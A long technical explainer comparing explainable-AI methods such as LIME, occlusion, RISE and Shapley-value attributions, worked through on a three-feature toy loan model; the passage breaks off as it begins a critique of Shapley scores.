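# Explainable AI methods compared: perturbation, Shapley values, relevance propagation, counterfactuals, rules and explanations in words

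## What explanation methods do, and a small loan model to test them on

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A model is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Training sets the model's internal numbers by fitting them to past examples. Each input fact is called a feature, such as income or age in a bank's lending model, a pixel in an image classifier, or a word in a system that sorts complaints.

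A person can follow some models from input to output just by reading them. The plainest case in the survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is the linear model,

$$y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n,$$

where $a_0$ is a starting value and each feature $x_i$ has its own fixed weight $k_i$. The sign of a weight shows whether more of the feature raises or lowers the prediction, and its size shows by how much. (Even this gets murky when features move together, as income and house price do. The weights then no longer show what each feature contributes.) Models of this kind are transparent, and so are short decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions.

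A deep neural network is opaque, and so is a gradient boosting model, which typically adds up the outputs of many small trees. A model can be opaque, or a "black box", without being secret. A bank's engineers may be able to print out every number in it and still have no idea why it turned somebody down. Such models are common in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting alone made up 32% of the AI uses they reported.

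A loan model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 may still be wrong about an applicant it refuses, and its accuracy figure gives her no hint of what to correct or contest. The people who build and run the model want reasons too. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 specialists in language technology why they use explanation methods, and sorted the answers under four purposes: to justify a decision, to control a system, to improve it, or to discover something new. Justification was the main purpose. Some interviewees said that clients, including doctors and patients, were afraid to rely on a system that gave no reasons. One recalled that explanations had helped to show why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. Others wanted to know why a model had gone wrong so that they could fix it. For seven of the 15, explanations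 were a main requirement of their work, which included projects in finance, medicine and matching résumés to jobs.

### The loan model

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: steady income, a clean payment record, and home ownership. These give eight possible types of applicant. The model approves those who have a steady income and either a clean record or a home.

| Steady income | Clean record | Owns a home | Decision | |
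|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | |
| yes | yes | no | approve | Ben |
| yes | no | yes | approve | |
| yes | no | no | refuse | |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | |
| no | yes | no | refuse | Ana |
| no | no | yes | refuse | |
| no | no | no | refuse | |

The model refuses Ana, who has a clean record but no steady income and no home. It approves Ben, who has a clean record and a steady income but no home.

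This model makes a good test because it is simple enough for anyone to check an explanation of Ana's refusal against the table. A model with 30 yes/no features would need a table of more than a billion rows. Like large models, this one has features that can substitute for each other. An applicant with an income needs either a clean record or a home, and neither helps without an income. So there is no single obvious number for how much Ben's clean record mattered, and methods can reasonably give different answers.

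A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The two can differ, as we can see by flipping one feature at a time and checking whether the decision changes. Losing either the income or the clean record would turn Ben's approval into a refusal, while gaining a home would change nothing. By this test, income and record matter equally in his case. Across all eight applicants, though, flipping the income changes six decisions, while flipping the record or home ownership changes two each. If a bank sent Ben the global ranking, it would wrongly suggest that his record mattered little, when the model would have refused him without a clean one.

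Some explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model is trained, whereas a transparent model's own working serves as its explanation. Most XAI techniques are post-hoc, according to Mumuni and Mumuni, who also warn that a post-hoc explanation may not match how the model reached its prediction. That risk is one argument for using a transparent model.

### What a method needs and what it returns

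Explanation methods differ mainly in how much access to the model they need and what form their explanations take.

Many methods require only that a tester can choose the model's inputs and see its decisions. The tester could resubmit Ana's application with the income box ticked, and again with the home box ticked, without knowing what kind of model is making the decisions. Methods that work this way are called model-agnostic, or plug-and-play. One example is LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's answers for inputs similar to a single case.

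Model-specific methods use a model's internal workings, so each method works only on certain kinds of model. Gradient-based methods, for instance, calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. This suits a neural network, whose arithmetic is mostly smooth, but doesn't work on a set of decision trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps. The advantage of model-specific methods is that they can use details of the model that plug-and-play methods can't access.

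Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in 2026, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In the survey, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into those systems as a constraint.

An outside auditor may have even less access. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a method for people who can see a proprietary system's predictions but cannot change its inputs. The method measures how well each feature value predicts the output, not how the output responds to a change. Suppose the lender's log of past decisions contains nobody with a steady income, a home and a bad record. Every decision in the log then fits a simpler rule, "steady income and clean record", and no method that relies on the log alone could establish that home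 ownership matters. A tester who could choose the inputs would find out by submitting one application with the missing combination.

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its part in one prediction. Most people call this feature importance. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For Ana, it would be that she would have got the loan if she had a steady income. A rule states conditions that go with an output. "No steady income, so refuse" is a rule, and it covers Ana and three other applicants in the table. An explanation can also be a sentence or two in ordinary language, like a loan officer might write. The same form can look different for different kinds of data. In the survey by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black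 box models*, attributions appear as a list of values for a table of data, a heat map for an image and highlighted words for a text. Bodria and colleagues also count prototypes, which are typical examples of a class, as explanations.

Popular labels for explanation methods often mix up the access a method needs to the model with the form of its answer. SHAP, probably the best-known method, uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features, which makes it a feature-importance method. Its KernelSHAP version is also model-agnostic, meaning it can be used with any model, while TreeSHAP is specific to tree-based models, as *XALIGN* (2026) notes. A team choosing between "SHAP", "feature importance" and "a model-agnostic method" may therefore be comparing three names for the same method.

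Academic surveys differ in how they classify explanation methods. Dhaini and colleagues call SHAP a feature-importance method and, a sentence later, a perturbation method, meaning one that changes inputs and observes the effect on the output. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, group SHAP with LIME as a "local surrogate". *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classes both counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that searches for if-then rules, as "example-based", whereas Bodria and colleagues put rules and counterfactuals in separate categories. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* sorts methods by whether they produce numbers, rules, text, pictures or mixtures of these.

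*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) drew on more than 70 surveys and first had to work out which terms were synonyms. According to *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023), existing taxonomies "rely primarily on subjective preferences". That paper proposes its own mathematical scheme, but the criticism seems fair. There is more agreement on which questions to ask about a method than on how to classify it. The list in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is typical: whether the method is local or global, whether it is model-agnostic or model-specific, what type of explanation it gives, and at what stage.

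### Terms for judging an explanation

To measure how much Ben's clean record contributed to his approval, a method has to compare his case with one in which the record is absent. The model has no input for "absent", so the method has to fill in a substitute, called the reference. The result depends heavily on this choice, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the reference is a bad record, Ben's approval turns into a refusal, and the clean record looks decisive. If the method draws the record at random from a pool of applicants, half of whom have clean records, his chance of approval falls from 1 to one half. If the reference is a typical customer who also has a clean record, the swap changes nothing and the record looks irrelevant.

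Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. For Sovrano and colleagues, a faithful explanation names only features that influence the output, omits only features that don't, and covers the model's entire rationale. The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed most wanted explanations to be faithful and simple.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. "We turned Ana down because she does not own a home" is plausible, since lenders like collateral, but it is unfaithful because owning a home would not have got her the loan. A faithful explanation may also look absurd because the model has picked up some accidental pattern in its training data, and then the engineers need to see the absurdity.

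Stability is how little an explanation changes between repeated runs, or between nearly identical inputs. Repeated runs can differ because many methods sample at random. For nearly identical inputs, Bodria and colleagues give a measure:

$$L_x = \max_{x' \in N_x} \frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'} \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $e_x$ is its explanation, and $N_x$ is a set of inputs similar to $x$. The fraction divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between their inputs, and $L_x$ is its largest value over $N_x$. A large $L_x$ means that two applicants who are almost alike can get very different reasons. The loan model is a poor test of stability, because its features are all yes or no and no two of its eight applicants are nearly identical. Stability also does not guarantee faithfulness, since a procedure that attributed every refusal to home ownership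 would be perfectly stable.

### Which methods people use

Researchers have proposed many explanation methods, but surveys discuss only a few of them regularly. Sovrano and colleagues examined 30 surveys published since 2022, which together covered over 100 algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five of the surveys, and 91% in fewer than ten. The few that recur include SHAP, LIME, Anchors and DiCE, a method for generating counterfactuals. These counts measure how often surveys cover a method, not how often people use it. They are also a weak guide to the standing of methods built for neural networks, because Sovrano and colleagues concentrated on methods that work across types of model.

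The interviews give a closer view of practice, and the specialists named much the same methods. All 15 specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used perturbation methods, and eight mentioned SHAP and seven LIME. Six used gradient-based methods, and three used something else, such as a decision tree that needs no further explanation. The sample is small, although the researchers contacted 94 people, and the interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. Most of the reported uses were classification tasks, for which SHAP and LIME are well suited. Both methods require a great deal of computing on large language models, and the researchers expect people who work with such models to rely on them less.

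Financial firms also favour attribution methods. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI also used some explanation method, and over half used three or more. The two most popular methods were feature importance, at 72%, and Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), at 64%. The survey used "feature importance" for a general ranking of features, and SHAP also scores features, so the two figures describe overlapping practices. Those shares are two years old. DIGIT reported that the proportion of responding firms that use AI has since risen from 75% to 86%, though the regulators warn that the two surveys differ in respondents and scope.

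Although these methods are widely used, only four of the 15 interviewees thought the ones they used were sufficient for their goals. The difficulties interviewees described included the computing resources needed to produce explanations, clients who could not make sense of them, and the lack of any agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good.

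## Probing a model from outside with LIME and related methods

Perturbation methods change a model's inputs and record its output. Their main attraction is that they work on any model you can query. A bank can run the same method on a neural network, a gradient boosting model and any later replacement, then compare the results. A supplier can allow such tests without revealing how its product works.

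These methods can also exploit the fact that a complex model may be simple near one input. A lending model with hundreds of features might treat students, pensioners and business owners very differently, but for people similar to one applicant, its decision might depend mainly on income and existing debt. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* to develop LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They accept that only the whole model can be a completely faithful explanation of itself, so they aim to match its behaviour near a single input.

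LIME is now ten years old and still in use. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) list it alongside SHAP as a way to find out why a model made its prediction for a particular patient. They consider LIME often the more efficient of the two for large datasets with many features.

### How LIME works

LIME first describes the input in units that a person can understand. For a text, these are the words it contains. For an image, they are "superpixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a table, they are usually ranges, such as "age between 37 and 48". The model itself may work with numbers that nobody could interpret. LIME then goes through these steps:

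1. Make many altered copies of the input by deleting words at random, greying out patches, or drawing new values for the features in a table.
2. Get the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to these weighted predictions.
5. Present that linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is

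$$\hat{g}_x = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model and $G$ is a family of simple models. Each candidate $g$ from that family is a surrogate, a stand-in for $f$ near $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated the surrogate is. LIME looks for the surrogate with the lowest total. For linear surrogates,

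$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a list of which units it keeps. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width, $\sigma$, sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. (KernelSHAP fits much the same regression with different weights.)

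For texts, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to $K$ words by setting $\Omega$ to infinity for any surrogate with more. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so they choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes on 2016 hardware.

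LIME passes some basic tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained transparent classifiers that used at most ten features for any one product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) later proved that, with enough samples, the version for tables gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model ignores and, when the model is linear, gives coefficients proportional to the model's own. The proportion depends on how LIME divides each feature into ranges.

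### Two neighbourhoods for Ana

Ana has a clean record but no income or home, and the model refused her. To apply LIME to her case, we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. There are only eight possible applicants, so we can use all of them instead of sampling at random, and we only have to choose how much weight each one gets.

If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

$$g = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{income} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{record} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{home}.$$

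Each coefficient equals the share of the eight decisions that change when that feature flips. Now suppose the fit covers only Ana and the three applicants who differ from her in one answer. Gaining an income gets her approved, while losing the clean record or gaining a home changes nothing. The coefficients become 1, 0 and 0. (LIME normally codes a feature by whether it matches Ana's value, which would reverse the signs for income and home.)

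Settings in between give answers in between. Let each changed answer multiply an applicant's weight by $r$, a number between 0 and 1. A weighted fit to all eight applicants then gives

$$\text{income: } 1 - \frac{r}{(1+r)^2}, \qquad \text{record: } \frac{r}{(1+r)^2}, \qquad \text{home: } \frac{r^2}{(1+r)^2}.$$

By the formula Garreau and von Luxburg give for LIME's default width, $r$ would be about 0.80 for three features.

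| Neighbourhood | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applicants, equal weight | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All eight, LIME's default width | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ana and her three nearest neighbours | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So the default is barely local here. By the same formula, a copy that differs from the original in every feature still gets about half the weight of an exact match, regardless of the number of features.

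The narrow fit reproduces all four of its decisions exactly and shows which single change would have got Ana the loan. But it doesn't show that her clean record would become essential once she had an income, as it is for Ben. The wide fit gives her record some weight but is less accurate, predicting 1/2 for someone with only an income, whom the model rejects. I would not call either fit wrong, but Ana would learn very little from the coefficients if the bank didn't say which neighbourhood they came from.

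### Occlusion and RISE

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, group LIME with two image methods, occlusion and RISE, because all three depend on a choice of neighbourhood. Occlusion is the simplest of the three. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a picture and recording the classifier's output at each position, to check whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. A large drop in the output means the prediction depends on the region the square covers.

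Covering one region at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. For example, the loan applicant has an income, a clean record and a home. The model still approves the loan when either the record or the home is removed, so each looks irrelevant, but it refuses when both are removed.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) gets around this by hiding many regions at once. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sets out, it drops cells at random from a coarse grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it slightly. It repeats this many times and gives pixel $i$ the score

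$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M)\, M_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M_i\right]},$$

where $M$ is a random mask, $x \odot M$ is the masked picture and $M_i$ is how visible the mask leaves pixel $i$. Apart from the masks' soft edges, this is the average prediction over all masks that leave the pixel visible. For the applicant with all three advantages, suppose each feature stays half the time and turns to "no" otherwise. Income then scores 3/4, and the record and home score 1/2 each, while a feature the model ignored would score 3/8. In the original tests, reported in *RISE* (2018), the method beat earlier ones on automatic measures and was competitive at pointing to the right object.

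### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise a bad model. They built a bad classifier on purpose by training it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

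They showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

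| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was lenient. It had no comparison group that looked at the photos a second time without the explanations, and a highlighted patch of snow makes this flaw easy to spot.

The paper also describes a flaw that nobody planted. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects.

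### Random samples, kernel width and impossible people

LIME can give two different explanations for the same prediction because it draws new random samples each time it runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gave an early warning of this uncertainty. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect on census records. The study used LIME's fitting procedure to explain 250 predictions by a random forest with six features. Drawing a second set of samples from the same pool of records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. If a lender's explanations were equally unstable, redrawing the samples would change the main reason given in about one refusal letter in 12.

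Burger also shuffled values between the sampled records, which broke the links between features. This changed the top feature in 16% to 20% of cases but barely changed the surrogates' accuracy on nearby real records. Two surrogates can therefore approximate a model equally well but give different features as the main reason for a prediction.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, so taking more samples makes the explanation more stable. The number needed can be very large, though, when there are many features and the kernel is narrow. Each sample also requires a query to the model, so adding samples can take a long time if the model is slow and cost more if its supplier charges for each use.

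With images, the stability of LIME's explanations depends heavily on how it divides up the picture. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on a scanned-document classifier and measured how closely the runs agreed on the ranking of image regions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 with one common superpixel method and 0.975 with a four-by-four grid. The grid probably scored so high in large part because it has only 16 regions to rank.

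The division into regions also affected what LIME could find. Earlier research had shown that classifiers trained on this dataset often rely on printed identification codes. When Telnoff and colleagues used boxes around pieces of text as the regions, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With another superpixel method, the code ranked in the top five in only five of those 15 documents. In the other ten, it ranked about 39th on average, because the small code had merged with the background.

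Changing the kernel width shifted Ana's coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found that it can also change a coefficient's sign, so the same feature may seem to help an applicant at one width and hurt her at another. They recommend a wide kernel, which avoids the range of widths where the coefficients are most erratic. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features.

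A wide neighbourhood is a problem because most of its samples lie far from the input. Burger fitted simple surrogates to a classifier of artificial data with two features, and only 4.3% of the samples used to test them fell close to the input. The squared error for those samples was twice the average for the whole neighbourhood (0.109 against 0.054). Burger had picked inputs on which the classifier was almost undecided, which are hard cases for a surrogate, but borderline applicants may be the most likely to ask for an explanation.

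LIME also draws each feature of a table separately, so it can produce people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's predictions for these people still affect the explanation. Burger found that adding random noise to five numerical census features made 73% of the resulting records physically impossible, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. On a set of six features that left out capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of the records from LIME's own sampler were impossible, but a detector flagged 36% of the sampler's records as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

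A model's owner can also manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations so that they mislead. Sarpong and Commey list this among the common failures of attribution methods.

### Proposed fixes

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than 40 variants of LIME. S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation requires, and BayLIME uses prior knowledge to make the regression more stable. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity. Anchors, from LIME's creators, replaces the coefficients with if-then rules.

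Many of the other variants change the sampling, and *ABLE* (2025) argues that the quality of the surrogate depends largely on the samples. DLIME uses similar real records instead of random ones, and MeLIME generates samples that resemble the data. Burger's results give this approach some support. Surrogates trained on nearby real records had a squared error of 0.006 on other nearby records, compared with 0.017 for LIME's usual sampling. The comparison favours the surrogates trained on real records, because Burger tested them on the same kind of records, and the two set-ups also differed in other ways. Sampling real records also requires access to them, which an outside auditor may not have.

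Another approach is to replace the linear surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines tighter sampling with a non-linear surrogate, and reports lower error than LIME on every dataset and all three types of classifier tested. Non-linear surrogates are harder to interpret, however, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that a surrogate has to be simple enough to interpret but flexible enough to follow the model. A small decision tree would meet both requirements for the loan model.

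A surrogate cannot correctly explain a prediction if its units, such as image patches, cannot represent the property that led to it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". Hiding patches of the photo will not reveal that the colour of the whole picture is responsible.

It is hard to tell which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the methods, and many papers compared their own variant only with the original LIME. A team can still check the explanations it gets from any variant. Burger recommends comparing the surrogate with the model on fresh inputs both close to the case and further out, checking the samples for impossible records, and repeating the explanation with different samples. Burger also suggests reporting the results separately, because a surrogate can do well on one check and badly on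 another.

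## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

LIME's coefficients for Ana changed with the width of the neighbourhood, and the method has no rule for choosing a width. Shapley values are instead derived from explicit conditions. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a sum together should split it. He listed a few conditions for a fair split and proved that only one split meets them all. In explainable AI, the players are the features, and the sum to be split is the difference between one prediction and a starting value, usually the model's average output. Researchers have explained models this way since the early 2000s. Lundberg and Lee made the approach popular in 2017 with SHAP.

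The loan model approves three of the eight types of applicant, so its average output is 3/8 if all eight are equally likely. Its output for Ana is 0. Shapley values divide the difference, −3/8, among her three features.

### The formula and its four rules

The calculation needs a value function, $v(S)$, which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Game theorists call $S$ a coalition. With $d$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

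$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ joins the coalition. As *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out, the weighted sum is the same as an average over orderings. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how far each one moves the expected output when its turn comes, and average over every possible order.

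*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) lists the four axioms that single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the starting value.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

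Only one split satisfies all four properties. In a game where three particular features earn 1 when all of them are present and nothing otherwise, symmetry gives the three equal shares, nullity gives every other feature zero, and efficiency makes the shares add up to 1, so each of the three gets a third. Every other game is a weighted sum of simple games like this one, so linearity determines its split too.

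The best argument for Shapley values is that they leave the user nothing to choose after $v$, whereas LIME requires choosing a kernel, a sampler and a number of features. The scores also add up exactly to the amount being explained. For a linear model, if absent features are filled in with values from the lender's records, the score of feature $i$ is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, which is what a person would work out from the model by hand.

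Dropping one of the rules allows other splits. The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition the same weight. It scores Ana's income at −13/32, her record at 3/32 and her home at −1/32. These scores add up to −11/32, but the total to explain is −12/32.

### Ana's refusal, one feature at a time

For Ana, let $v(S)$ be the average output over all applicants who match her on the features in $S$.

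| Known about Ana | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 |
| No income | 0 |
| Clean record | 1/2 |
| No home | 1/4 |
| No income, clean record | 0 |
| No income, no home | 0 |
| Clean record, no home | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. Each row below adds up to −3/8.

| Order of arrival | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, home | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
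| Income, home, record | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Record, income, home | −1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Record, home, income | −1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Home, income, record | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Home, record, income | −1/2 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | −5/12 | +1/12 | −1/24 |

Ana's lack of income accounts for most of the reduction in her chance of approval, while her clean record raises it slightly. Her lack of a home lowers it slightly, even though having a home would not have got her the loan. The score for home comes entirely from the two orders in which home is added first. Her income is still unknown then, and someone without a home is less likely to be approved than the average applicant.

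Ben's scores under the same value function are +5/12 for income, +7/24 for his record and −1/12 for his lack of a home. They add up to 5/8, the difference between the average prediction and his approval.

### What an absent feature means

Shapley's axioms apply to a game that someone has already defined. They don't determine what a model should output when an applicant's income is unknown. That depends on the value function, which Sarpong and Commey say is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

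The simplest option is to give absent features the values of one reference applicant. Ana's scores then depend on which applicant the lender compares her with.

| Reference | Output to start from | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight types, equally likely | 3/8 | −5/12 | +1/12 | −1/24 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| An applicant with only an income | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| An applicant with none of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

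All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same refusal. The last row is all zeros because the model also refuses the reference applicant and every mixture of that applicant's answers with Ana's. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a version that draws its references from counterfactuals, which in Ana's case would mean comparing her with Ben. The SHAP library implicitly uses a random baseline, which averages over many references.

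When the references come from real records, Shapley values can be interventional or conditional. Interventional values come from inserting Ana's known features into other people's records, whether or not the resulting combinations make sense. Conditional values come from averaging only over people who share her known features. The two agree when the features are independent, as they are when all eight applicants are equally likely, and generally differ otherwise.

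Suppose a simpler model approves everyone with a steady income and nobody else. The application form also has a field for a work email address, which the model doesn't use. Half the applicants have both and half have neither. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average prediction is 1/2 and the prediction for someone with neither is 0, so the Shapley values for that person must add up to −1/2. Interventional values assign −1/2 to income and 0 to the email address. Conditional values assign −1/4 to each, because anyone without a work email address also has no steady income.

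Researchers often describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". One argument for interventional values is that it seems wrong to tell an applicant that her lack of a work email counted against her when the model never used it. But interventional values depend on the model's output for people with a work email and no income, and there are no such people. A second model that used only the email address would make the same decision about every real applicant. Its interventional scores for income and email would be swapped relative to the first model's, while the conditional scores would be identical for both models.

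Interventional values seem the better choice for a lender that must explain what its model did with an application. Conditional values suit a medical researcher who cares less about the model than about which measurements go with a disease. Conditional values are harder to compute because few records may match a patient on ten measurements at once, in which case the researcher has to estimate the average. Neither kind shows what would happen in the world if Ana found a job, which might also help her keep a clean record. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions, rarely stated in studies, about how the data arose.

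### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and the cost of exact scores

Ana's case needed eight coalition values. The number doubles with every extra feature, and each value may be an average over many records. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that computing exact Shapley values is #P-complete for weighted voting games, which puts it in a class of counting problems that computer scientists generally believe have no fast exact method.

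KernelSHAP turns the calculation into a regression. It fits a linear function of which features are present to the coalition values, and forces the fit to be exact for the empty coalition and the full one. Every other coalition gets the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With these weights, a fit to all the coalitions returns the exact Shapley values. For three features, all six weights are 1/3, and an ordinary least-squares fit to Ana's table gives −5/12, +1/12 and −1/24. For ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, because a single feature's effect is clearest in very small and very large coalitions. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives high weight only to the copies that keep most of the original.

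In practice, KernelSHAP samples the coalitions. If it draws 2,000 of them and fills in the absent features from 100 background records, one explanation takes 200,000 model evaluations. Because of the sampling, the scores vary somewhat between runs, as LIME's do.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of decision trees. Suppose it compares an applicant with one background record. Each end point of a tree, or leaf, has a path of conditions leading to it. Say that $a$ features on the path satisfy their conditions only with the applicant's values, and $b$ features only with the background record's values. A mixture of the two people reaches the leaf exactly when it takes the $a$ features from the applicant and the $b$ features from the background record. If the leaf's output is $w$, each of the $a$ features gets

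$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the $b$ features gets

$$-w\,\frac{a!\;(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

Linearity lets TreeSHAP add these amounts over every leaf and every tree, then average over the background records. The running time grows with the number of leaves and records, not the number of coalitions, which makes exact scores practical for gradient boosting models. TreeSHAP can also use the share of training cases that went down each branch instead of background records, which can give different scores.

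Some newer methods exploit other kinds of structure. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) deals with "product games", in which adding feature $i$ multiplies the coalition's value by a fixed factor $u_i$. Imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. At time $t$, every other feature has already arrived with probability $t$. If the empty coalition is worth 1, the Shapley value becomes

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} \bigl(1 - t + t\,u_j\bigr)\,dt.$$

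The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in $t$, so standard numerical integration can compute the integral exactly from about $d/2$ values of $t$. A game with 100 features needs about 50 values instead of $2^{100}$ coalitions. *QuadraSHAP* also derives error bounds that justify using fewer values when a small error is acceptable. These guarantees cover the integration but not the error from using a limited set of background records, so a lender with an unrepresentative background sample would get Shapley values that are precise but measured against the wrong population.

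### A feature that decides everything and scores zero

Létoffé and colleagues object to the scores themselves, even when they are computed exactly. Their main example is a small decision tree with three features. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives this tree a fictional setting, in which a college predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. Feature 1 is whether the student is an honours student, feature 2 is whether she comes from an urban household, and feature 3 is her field: humanities, arts or sciences.

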